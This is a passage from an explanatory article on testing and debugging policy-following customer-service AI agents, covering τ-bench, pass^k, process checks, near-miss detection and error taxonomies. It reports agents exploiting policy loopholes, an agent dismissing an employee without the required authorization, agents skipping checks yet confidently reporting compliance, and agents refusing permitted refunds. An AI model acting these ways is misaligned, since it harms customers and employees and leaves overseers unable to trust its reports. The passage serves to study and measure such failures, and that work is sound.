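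Wu and Gong then added the general rules to the prompt, but still withheld the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was restricted. The violation rate in risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. With the rules, rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for the small GPT-5.4 nano. The rules probably made the models more cautious, since the prompt still didn't identify which files were safe. More cautious models may also refuse harmless requests, but the study counted only violations, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

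Access to the missing facts helped more. A program that could look up each file's permitted readers and each contact's status judged 93.0% of the original runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that saw only the visible content. However, the program depends on complete records. In a separate test, it caught every violation at first, but only about half after Wu and Gong removed half of the records at random.

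The holiday-home company can fix this by letting the agent or the refund tool read the dispute record. An auditor can find such gaps by asking, for each condition in the policy, where the agent would find out whether it is met.

### Rewrite, accept or refer

For a true loophole, the policy's owner can rewrite the clause, accept several answers or send the case to a person. Rewriting has the most evidence. When Anthropic stated in the airline policy that its purpose was to prevent any route to a flight change, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave their agents a clarified returns policy, average scores rose on every measure their AI judge applied. Agents did worse when a fixed rule decided the outcome instead, because the rule sometimes contradicted their reasoning.

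In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two methods from law. They revised ambiguous rules, as a regulator clarifies a statute, and gave models instructions for interpreting rules, like the conventions courts follow. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, each method made a panel of models agree more often about whether a response followed a rule. The rules were general rules of conduct for AI models, not business policies. A whole panel can also agree on a reading the company never intended, so agreement doesn't prove that a rule is good.

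A rewritten clause needs the same four tests as the original. Suppose the company decides to count the 14 days to the original check-in date. That stops the guest who moved her stay from June to July from getting a larger refund by doing so. But another guest, who booked for 12 July and then moved her stay to 12 June, could now cancel on 3 June, nine days before her stay, and get most of her money back.

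Accepting several answers is mainly useful in testing. The company can mark both A2 and A4 as correct for the guest who moved her stay, or report scores on ambiguous cases separately, as Cao does. In live service, two guests with identical cases could then get different amounts of money. That might be tolerable if the choice is between two equivalent vouchers, but it is hard to defend if one guest gets a refund and the other gets nothing.

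Sending the case to a person makes sense when the situation is rare or the company hasn't decided what it wants. But staff may disagree just as the annotators did, so someone has to record each decision and turn repeated decisions into rules. Referral also works only if the agent notices that the policy doesn't settle the case. A model trained only on random decision trees, where exactly one branch always fits, gets no practice at this.

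## Measuring whether the agent takes the right action

Once every test case has an agreed answer, a company can measure how often its agent gives that answer. The simplest tests check one decision at a time. Stricter ones run a whole conversation, repeat it several times, or inspect each step the agent took. The same agent can score very differently on these tests, so a claim such as "90% accurate" means little unless you know which test it comes from.

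### One decision with all the facts supplied

In the simplest test, the model gets the policy and the facts of a case and returns an action. For the guest whose father is in hospital, the input would include both dates and the letter, and the labelled answer would be A3. Su and colleagues scored their models at Airbnb this way.

Overall accuracy can hide a branch that the agent always gets wrong. The agent that ignores emergencies, for example, is right in seven of the eight combinations of facts, so its overall accuracy is 87.5%. If the company instead calculates accuracy for each action and averages the results, that agent scores 75%, and the 0% for A3 shows where the problem is.

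Scores on small tests can also vary a lot by chance. If an agent gets 90 of 100 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. A new version that gets 93 right may be no better. If only three of the 100 cases involve emergencies, the test provides almost no evidence about A3.

This kind of test works well for comparing two ways of writing a policy, or a model before and after fine-tuning, because little else varies. But it leaves out much of the agent's job, including asking for the letter.

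### A whole conversation, scored by its result

τ-bench tests the whole job. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy and a set of tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's simulated database with the one expected result. It also checks that the agent's messages include any information the customer needed.

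In one retail task, Yao and colleagues have the customer ask to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the bottle's return, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can word its messages however it likes and look up records in any order.

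In 2024, the best of the 12 models tested, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. The older GPT-3.5 completed 20% and 11%.

Sierra followed τ-bench with τ²-bench in June 2025. It added a telecoms company whose customers have to carry out some steps on their own devices while the agent guides them. τ³-bench revised the airline tasks and added spoken calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents.

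Recent scores vary widely between these tests. When Sierra launched τ³-bench, it reported that text agents completed about 85% of tasks if they could reason before answering and about 54% if they couldn't. Voice agents completed 26 to 38% when the calls included accents, background noise and interruptions. On the banking tasks, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded about 25% of the time, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. A later Sierra update discussing Claude Opus 4.7 implies that the best banking score had risen to about 37%.

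An agent can pass a test without using the policy. Yao and colleagues checked for this by removing the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61% to 57%, probably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less obvious, its score fell from 33% to 11%. Any company can run the same check on its own test.

A failure does not always mean that the agent misread a rule. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop and found that about a quarter were wrong decisions under the policy. In more than half, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.

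The mix of tasks also affects the score. Kang and colleagues divided the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench into 24 where the agent must avoid making a forbidden change and 26 where it must make a permitted one. GPT 5.4 succeeded in 87% of attempts at the first group and 43% at the second. An agent that refused every request would probably pass many of the 24 tasks, so a company should report the two scores separately.

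Public test tasks can also end up in an agent's instructions. Princeton removed one agent design from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the design's worked examples included tasks from the test.

### Repeating the same task

Language models can respond differently to the same request, so one successful run doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

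C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. There are 15 ways to choose two successful attempts and 28 ways to choose any two, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Squaring the 75% success rate gives 0.56, but this overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises its expected square.

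Pass^k falls quickly as k grows. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. On the retail tasks in 2024, GPT-4o scored 61% on a single attempt but below 25% on pass^8.

Pass^k differs from pass@k, which many coding tests report. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the agent with 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass@2 is 0.96. Pass@k is a sensible measure when a programmer can discard failed attempts, but not when a failed attempt means a company has paid the wrong guest a refund it can't take back.

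Pass^k also helps distinguish two kinds of unreliable agent. One agent always succeeds on 75% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Another has a 75% chance of success on every task. Both average 75%, but the first has a pass^8 of 0.75 and the second 0.10. The company may be able to fix the first agent by rewriting a few rules or sending certain cases to staff, whereas the second could fail on any case.

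Kang and colleagues' results for GPT 5.4, without their added guidance, fall between these extremes.

| Part of τ²-bench | Tasks | Average success per attempt | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64% | 46% |
| Retail | 114 | 80% | 60% |
| Telecoms | 114 | 38% | 19% |

If every airline task had the same 64% chance of success, pass^4 would be about 17%. It is actually 46%, which means that failures cluster on particular tasks, so identifying those tasks is worthwhile.

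An agent that always refuses the guest with the letter has a pass^k of zero on her case, even though it is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency separately from success. Its consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

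Rabanser and colleagues used 12 measures. Besides consistency, the measures cover whether the agent copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. The researchers tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors.

The models generally performed well when tools failed at random, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. They tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, which matters when a procedure fixes the order. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

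The overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with larger gains on the airline tasks than on the general ones. That comparison depends on how Rabanser and colleagues combined their measures, and 26 tasks is a small sample. They left rule-breaking out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but severe harm. A company might likewise set a separate limit on wrongful refunds that applies no matter how consistent the agent becomes.

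### Checking the steps as well as the result

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could pass τ-bench after processing a return without the explicit customer agreement that the policy requires. An outcome check tests only the final result, so it can't detect this violation. A process check tests the steps the agent took. A run that reaches the right result but doesn't follow a required step is called a false pass.

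In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 120 simulated customer-service tasks covering banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. They first turned regulations and company procedures into 53 "rule cards". Each card gives the source of a requirement, when it applies, what the agent must do, and what evidence the record should contain.

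One card comes from Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. If a customer reports an error by phone and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must tell her about the requirement and give her the address to send it to. The test requires the agent to do this before asking her to confirm the dispute form. An agent that doesn't give her this information fails, even if it files the same dispute as an agent that passes.

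Program code checks requirements such as the order of steps and whether the submitted form matches what the customer confirmed. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the record against requirements that depend on meaning, such as not promising an outcome the company can't guarantee. A run fails if the agent misses any requirement, even a minor one.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False pass |
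|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| All 840 runs | 69.3% | 13.8% | 55.5% |

Four out of five runs with the right outcome broke at least one requirement. In one insurance task, GPT-5.4 mini read the policy summary, prepared a claim review, corrected it and got the customer's confirmation. The submitted review was correct, but the agent never checked whether the person reporting the claim was authorized to do so.

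These results are better evidence about false passes in general than about which model is best. Each model attempted each task only once, so there is no pass^k, and chance could explain many of the differences between models. Only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant. Stronger models that weren't tested as agents, including the judge, might do better.

The judge makes mistakes too. Yu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of a software-engineering expert on 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini. The expert agreed with only 23 of the judge's 33 passes (69.7%), but with 83 of its 87 fails. Overall, the judge passed too many of these runs, so its errors may have made the agents look better than they were. Yu and colleagues had also used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs could be lower.

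This judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false passes, and the code found a violation in the other 137. Counting only the violations the code found, about 24% of the runs with the right outcome were still false passes. Some of the coded rules come from company procedures rather than law, so a false pass doesn't necessarily mean the agent broke the law. In 47 false passes, for example, agents broke a company rule about reading an insurance policy summary first.

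A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded 720 of the runs and gave a similar overall pass rate, 14.7% compared with 13.9% from the first judge. But GLM-5.1's score rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. A company choosing between two models with close scores should therefore check whether a different judge ranks them the same way.

One of the paper's comparisons depends almost entirely on the scoring. Normally the agent prepares a form and the software submits it once the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, the share of runs passing both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but the scoring included rules against direct submission. Without the checks on how forms were submitted, the share was 18.3%, too close to 20.8% to show a real difference. According to the paper, both modes also used the same recorded runs, with no reruns, which is hard to reconcile with their outcome rates of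 64.2% and 67.5%.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar gap when it re-examined successful τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, the three models in the loophole audit. Depending on the model and the domain, 27 to 78% of the successes included a violation. GPT-5's pass^4 on the retail tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.24 when runs with violations no longer counted as successes. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on these tasks under the original rule, 68% to 61%, but lower under the stricter one, 16% to 27%.

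Cao and colleagues counted false statements, such as telling a customer about a rule that doesn't exist, as well as skipped steps. They used GPT-5 as the judge, then reviewed by hand all 131 airline runs it had flagged as false passes and agreed with about 94 to 95% of its verdicts. That review couldn't show how many violations the judge had missed.

Skipped steps can be common even in tests scored entirely by code. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models in six domains, and 58% of the failed checks were for required tool calls that the agent never made.

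### When the agent is right by luck

Suppose a guest writes that she booked last night and wants to cancel, and the agent gives a full refund without opening the booking. If she is telling the truth, the refund is correct and the database matches the expected result. If she actually booked in May, the agent would give the same refund, and it would be wrong.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near-miss and describe a way to detect it. For each tool call that changes a record, they take code that enforces the relevant policy rule. The code for the 24-hour rule, for example, has to look up the booking time. They then check whether the agent made that lookup, or another that returns the same information, earlier in the run. If it made neither, it acted without the facts it needed.

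Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on the airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-bench, with four attempts per task. Among runs in which the agent changed a record, 8 to 17% contained a near-miss, though the final result could still be correct. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may do better.

The method depends on how well the search recognises equivalent lookups. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand for comparison. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of these labels, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported many near-misses that weren't there.

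A lookup also doesn't prove that the agent used the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests agents that have to follow long company handbooks, describes agents that retrieved every fact they needed and then ignored what they found. An agent that opened the May booking and still gave a full refund would pass the near-miss test but fail an outcome check.

### Matching the measure to the decision

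The right measure depends on what the company has to decide.

| Decision | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy format or trained model to use | Accuracy on single decisions, for each action | Failure to ask for facts or use tools |
| Whether the agent is ready for a trial with staff watching | Simulated conversations with an outcome check | Skipped steps |
| Whether it can issue refunds unsupervised | pass^k, with a separate limit on serious errors | Situations absent from the test |
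| Whether it gives required notices and gets consent | Process checks, with people reviewing some verdicts | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| Whether it would accept a false claim | Near-miss detection, plus test customers who lie | Checks whose results the agent ignored |

In live service, nobody has prepared an expected database for each customer, and error messages don't reliably reveal failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that in 78% of observed failures on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Near-miss detection and many process checks need only the record of the conversation and tool calls, so a company can also run them on real cases.

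### How simulated customers distort the scores

All the conversation tests above use a language model as the customer, and its mistakes can count against the agent. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, reviewed τ-bench conversations by hand and found that simulated customers departed from their instructions, usually late in the conversation. If a simulated guest is supposed to cancel her stay but agrees to move it instead, the agent may do what she asks and still fail the test.

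The simulated customer's mistakes can also help the agent. Cao and colleagues found cases in which the customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs passed by accident. For example, an agent about to make a wrongful refund would get credit for leaving the database unchanged.

Simulated customers can be too trusting. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether it had the features she wanted. Simulated customers can also be too careful. In *CXBENCH*, they compare each form with a private list of the correct facts before confirming it, whereas a real customer in a hurry might approve a form with the wrong date.

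The simulated customer also affects pass^k, because its wording changes from one attempt to the next. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts may have failed the other two because those conversations were harder. Pass^k is still a reasonable test of whether the agent can handle different customers, but it doesn't isolate the agent's own inconsistency. To isolate it, the company would have to replay the same customer messages, which works only while the agent's replies stay close enough to the original ones for those messages to make sense.

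Researchers have begun to compare simulated customers with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that agents succeeded at different rates with simulated customers than with people, and concluded that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes.

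A simulated customer can sound natural and still give misleading scores. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a method called CUE, which tests whether an agent shows the same pattern of successes and failures with simulated users as with real ones. The holiday-home company could do this on a small scale by having staff play guests in some of its test cases. If the agent asks simulated guests for a hospital letter but doesn't ask when a staff member writes three angry messages in a row, the simulated score for A3 is too high.

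## Finding where and why the agent misapplies the policy

Suppose tests show that the holiday-home company's agent often refuses guests who have a hospital letter. The agent may never ask about emergencies, it may read the letter and then ignore it, or it may fail to apply the rule after a long conversation about something else. All three faults lead to the same wrong action, A4, but a clearer policy would fix only some of them. To find the cause, researchers either change one feature of the policy at a time and compare scores, or read the records of failed runs.

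### Depth and number of values

Liu and colleagues took the first approach with CC-Gen, the program that generated their artificial policies. It has two main settings. Task(N) sets both the number of tasks in the policy and the number of values the agent must work out for each task, so Task(5) means five tasks with five values each. A value might be an amount or a category to enter in a tool call. Workflow(K) sets how deeply the if-else rules for each value are nested. The cancellation policy has a depth of three and yields one value, the action.

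The agent gets the whole request at once and has no customer to talk to, so a simulated customer's mistakes can't affect the score. The table gives Qwen-3-32B's full results with the policy in its prompt. The figures in brackets are estimates of its accuracy on each value.

| Tasks, and values per task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% (94%) | 79% (92%) | 68% (88%) |
| 5 | 82% (96%) | 62% (91%) | 53% (88%) |
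| 8 | 75% (96%) | 47% (91%) | 42% (90%) |
| 12 | 71% (97%) | 25% (89%) | 11% (83%) |

The estimates assume that each request involves one task and that errors are independent. If the agent gets each value right with probability p, it gets all five right with probability p⁵. At a depth of one, p⁵ = 0.82, so p is about 0.96. At a depth of three, p⁵ = 0.53, so p is about 0.88. The deeper rules triple the error rate on each value, from about 4% to about 12%.

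The estimates also suggest that nesting depth and the number of values lower accuracy in different ways. Deeper nesting makes each value harder to get right. Adding values mostly gives the agent more chances to fail, since its accuracy on each value hardly changes between three and eight values. The hardest setting is an exception, because Qwen-3-32B got all twelve values right only 11% of the time, when 88% accuracy on each value would have given about 22%.

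If errors tend to occur in the same runs, the true accuracy per value is lower than these estimates. Task(N) also lengthens the policy as it adds values, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more values from the effect of a longer policy.

Some models did much worse as the rules got deeper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84% on the easiest setting, roughly matching Qwen-3-32B, but at a depth of three it scored 64% with three tasks and 6% with five. Larger databases made little difference to any model. These are 2025 results on models that are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the scores. Individual scores are also noisy. With three tasks, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better at a depth of three than at a depth of two.

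The number of rules that apply at once seems to have a similar effect to the number of values. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) tested three open agents that work in a web browser. The agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one rule applied, and 7.1% when five or more did. The tasks with more rules may also have been harder in other ways.

### Tests built on realistic procedures

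A generated policy has a regular shape, whereas real procedures can be wide, deep or both. *SOP-Maze* (2025) has 397 tasks from 23 real business scenarios. In 13 scenarios the model must pick the right option from many, and in the other ten it must follow a long chain of conditions. According to *SOP-Maze* (2026), the conference version, nearly all leading models struggled. The paper sorts their errors into three types: losing track of the procedure's path, misreading the way people talk, and making mistakes with times or arithmetic.

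Another test helps show which condition an agent overlooks. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generated cases by choosing which conditions hold and which fail. To book a driving test, for instance, a customer has to be old enough, be eligible and ask for a valid time slot. One case meets all three conditions, another fails only on the time slot, and another fails only on eligibility. A similar set for the cancellation policy would include both the guest with the letter and an otherwise identical guest without one, so it would reveal whether an agent ignored emergencies.

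Li and colleagues wrote every rule twice, as text for the agent and as code for the checker. A run passes only if:

- the agent never acts while a condition is unmet;
- its final database matches the one the code produces;
- it makes every required check before the action that depends on it.

GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 cases. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only on the healthcare cases because of its cost. It passed 92% of those, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024. The test has since become *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven customer-service domains and has 167 tools.

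The similarly named *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) is a separate test from Amazon. For its first version, a language model wrote procedures for ten industries, and people corrected them. Nandi and colleagues then made some of them harder to use by adding irrelevant background, outdated alternatives and unnecessary tools that resembled the right ones. An agent that called tools directly completed 27% of the tasks, and one that wrote out its reasoning between calls completed 48%. When agents had far more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one almost every time. The newer edition, *SOP-Bench* (2026), has more than 2,000 tasks in 12 domains and uses procedures written by human experts.

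*HANDBOOK.md* uses much longer documents: handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, which experts adapted from real industry policies for ten fictional companies. The agent has files, email and other office tools, and gets an ordinary request, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Each task changes some of the handbook's names, limits or deadlines, so an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before.

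Code checks an average of 12.7 requirements per task, and a run passes only if it meets them all. More than a quarter of the requirements cover things the agent must not do. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three departing employees at a university. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, so an agent that adds a fourth interview fails.

A task can also be hard because of the customer or the database records. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a harder version of τ²-bench. A program generated varied sequences of tool calls, and a language model then wrote a customer's story and database records to fit each sequence. Another model made the tasks harder without changing the correct tool calls. It could make the customer vaguer or have her demand something the policy forbids, and it added decoy records, such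 as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the new airline and telecoms tasks, at 64% and 72%, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on the retail tasks, at 61%. With the same simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 94% on the original telecoms tasks but 61% on the new ones. Keren and colleagues read the 15 tasks that no agent solved and found all of them valid, so faulty answer keys probably explain little of the drop.

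Two agents' success rates on the airline and retail tasks fell by 36 to 55% after the changes. The correct tool calls were the same in both versions, so the drop must come from the customers and the decoys. An agent that chooses a decoy flight may understand every rule, so a low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem with the policy.

### Where newer models have closed the gap

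The top score on *HANDBOOK.md*, a test built by the data company Surge AI, has more than doubled since June 2026. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 21.9% of runs. Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2% in July, and the leaderboards on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page now show Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7%. By the same calculation as for CC-Gen, a score of 52% on tasks with about 13 requirements corresponds to roughly 95% accuracy on each requirement.

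Many failed runs came close to passing. If the scoring allowed one missed requirement, Opus 4.8 would have passed about 46% of runs instead of 21.9%. But the missed requirement was often an important safeguard, such as an approval or an instruction to put a case on hold. Higher reasoning settings didn't reliably help. They raised Opus 4.8's score by three points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

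Current models do better when they only have to judge a proposed action than when they must also gather the evidence and act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent and connects it to its tools). In 86 cases, the agent only had to say whether to allow, block or defer a given action, and the best combinations of model and harness were right 97.7% of the time. In another 131 cases, the agent had to gather the evidence with tools and then take one action, and the best combination succeeded 61.1% of the time.

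The two sets contained different cases, but Lin and colleagues also tested three combinations on the same cases both ways. Each was right at least 95% of the time when it only had to judge the action, and at most 52% of the time when it had to investigate and act. Once they had gathered all the required evidence, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

Random decision trees supply all the facts, so training on them develops the part of the job that large current models already do well, at least on policies as simple as those in these cases. The training may still help smaller models, or models that face deeply nested rules.

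### Six kinds of error

The table sorts errors by what went wrong. The examples come from the holiday-home company, and the last column gives the first remedy to try.

| Error | Example | What the record shows | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch | A guest who booked this morning for a stay in August pays the A2 fee | The right facts, then an action from another branch | Make every "otherwise" explicit, or train the model on similar decisions |
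| Skipped check | The agent never asks about emergencies | No question or lookup for one of the conditions | Block the action in code until the check is on record |
| Wrong value | The agent counts 15 days from 3 June to 12 June | A value that doesn't match the booking record or a correct calculation | Have code look up or calculate the value |
| Forgotten rule | After a long discussion of new dates, the agent sends a refund without first stating the amount | The agent quoted or followed the rule earlier in the run | Repeat the rule at the step where it applies |
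| Refusal of a permitted request | A guest cancels 20 days ahead, and the agent says it can't give refunds | No action, although the case meets the conditions for one | State what the agent may do, and add permitted cases to the tests |
| Acting when no rule applies | A guest drops two nights out of seven, and the agent invents a partial refund | An action that no clause supports | Add a default, such as passing the case to a person |

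These remedies won't always work. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, a university vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. The handbook forbids this without written authorization from either of two named people, neither of whom is the vice-president. In one run, GPT-5.5 looked for the authorization, found none and dismissed the employee anyway. It revoked her access, requested her final pay and announced her departure to colleagues.

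This is a wrong-branch error because the agent had the decisive fact but took the action meant for an authorized dismissal. The rule was already clear, so rewriting it probably wouldn't have helped. *HANDBOOK.md* suggests that an immediate request can outweigh a standing rule, even when the agent can quote the rule. A dismissal tool that required the authorization would have prevented this error.

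Gemini 3.5 Flash skipped a check in another task. A pharmacy's handbook requires laboratory results from the past six months and forbids staff from submitting a request to the insurer with older ones. The patient's result was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. The model submitted the request without opening the file.

Agents often act before they have finished checking. In Lin and colleagues' single-action cases, the agent did this in 37 to 67% of the runs in which it attempted an action, depending on the model and harness. Some of these runs may have been false passes.

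Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Agents on three of the models still acted in about half of the runs. In nearly all of those runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. A warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect. This suggests a company should enforce important checks in code instead of adding another reminder to the prompt.

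A wrong value can come from the agent's reasoning, even when its tools return the right facts. In a *HANDBOOK.md* finance task, any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. One $7,500 item had an approval message from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Opus 4.8 found the message and looked up the sender's profile, but then misidentified the analyst as the company's finance controller in its written reasoning and cleared the item. An auditor can find this error by comparing the name and job title in the profile with those in the agent's reasoning.

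The same case shows why forgotten rules are hard to identify. *HANDBOOK.md* reports that agents lose details over tasks that average 30 tool calls, and Surge AI uses the expense case as an example. But Opus 4.8 remembered that the item needed a manager's approval and lost track of a fact about the approver. Repeating the rule would not have helped, but a program that checked the approver's role would have. To show that an agent forgot a rule, the company needs a run in which the agent applied the rule early on and later broke it without mentioning the rule.

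Reducing one kind of error can increase another. In the single-action cases, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of runs with one harness and 29% with another. But it failed to act at all in 1% of runs with the first harness and 37% with the second, so the overall failure rate hardly changed. A company that counted only improper refunds would think the second harness was much better and would overlook the guests who didn't get refunds they were entitled to.

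Policies rarely list everything an agent should leave alone, so it is easy to miss when an agent acts without an applicable rule. Checks like the calendar count in *HANDBOOK.md* can catch this because they fail any run with an extra change. When a run fails such a check, someone should first confirm that the policy has no applicable rule, rather than an ambiguous one.

Li and colleagues found that insistent or misleading customers generally cause agents to commit more violations. But in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a requester's assurance that someone had already checked a missing record made agents less likely to act.

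### Tracing a failure to its cause

A run can contain several errors, and an early one often causes the later ones. If the agent misreads the check-in date, it may choose the wrong branch, calculate the wrong refund and send the guest an incorrect message. The first error is therefore usually the one to fix. Later errors still matter if they would have happened anyway, such as sending money without the guest's agreement.

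The agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it followed the policy. In *HANDBOOK.md*, nearly every failed run ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which never opened the laboratory result, reported that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Logs of tool calls and database changes are more reliable because ordinary software records them, not the agent. The agent's written reasoning can help explain an error, as in the expense case, but an auditor should check it against those logs.

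Even a full record may fit more than one explanation. The company can then rerun the case several times with one change, much as Lin and colleagues compared judging an action with investigating it. Suppose the agent refuses the guest with the letter in eight out of ten runs. The company could try these changes in turn:

1. Put all the facts in the prompt, including the letter. If the refusals stop, the agent was failing to gather the facts.
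2. If they continue, also tell the agent that A3 is the matched branch. If that stops them, the agent was choosing the wrong branch.
3. If the agent still refuses, look for a fault in the transfer tool or an instruction that conflicts with the policy.

To test whether the agent has forgotten a rule, the company can repeat the rule just before the decision and change nothing else. If the agent then follows it, the rule probably needs to appear at that step. If the agent can't look up a fact it needs, the company should fix that first.

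Ten runs are enough to show a large change, such as a drop from eight refusals to none, but a drop from eight to six could easily be chance. The company should also test the fix on other cases that failed the same way, because a change that corrects one guest's case may not correct the others.

The fault may also lie in the harness. Lin and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-Flash with two harnesses on the same 570 cases and counted a case as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded. The overall results were similar, but 134 cases were solved with only one harness, 75 with the first and 59 with the second. A company should run its failed cases with a second harness before paying to retrain a model.

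## Generating decision-tree training data

To retrain a model, a company needs past cases with the right action marked, but few of its own records are usable. Suppose the holiday-home company's log of the guest whose father was in hospital has her message, her booking and the closing note "passed to specialist". It doesn't show that someone opened the letter from the ward, or that the letter was the reason for the transfer. A closing note of "no refund" would be even less useful, because nobody could tell whether staff had asked about an emergency. Su and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to cost, since writing down every article and fact takes time.

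A company can pay its staff to record more. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 Airbnb support staff labelled more than 5,000 cases while serving customers, at about 11 cases a day each. Among other things, they marked whether the articles an AI system had used were relevant, and added any it had missed. Human reviewers and a language model then checked whether these labels fitted the replies the customers received. The agreement score for relevance was 0.92, compared with 0.44 under the old process. In that process, annotators worked from logs and each model update took three months.

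Some details are also easier to record on the spot. In a second trial of about 2,000 cases, agreement on which articles were missing was 76.5% when staff labelled during the conversation and 63.9% when they labelled afterwards. But even good labels of this kind identify the article without the condition that decided the case, so a model trained on them wouldn't learn why the guest with the letter gets A3 and the guest without one gets A4.

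### Airbnb's procedure

Su and colleagues avoided labelling by having their program pick the correct branch first and then build the rest of the policy around it. The program draws on two collections. One contains conditions from Airbnb's internal knowledge base, such as what a customer wants or how they paid. The other contains customers' queries and the booking data that Airbnb's systems returned, with private information removed or anonymized.

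1. **Sample a matched branch.** The program picks a query, a list of facts, and a branch made of one intent condition and several context conditions. The query and facts must satisfy all of them.
2. **Add divergent branches, which don't fit the case.** The program either changes some of the conditions in the matched branch or inserts an unrelated branch. Changing the intent, which sits at the root, starts a new tree.
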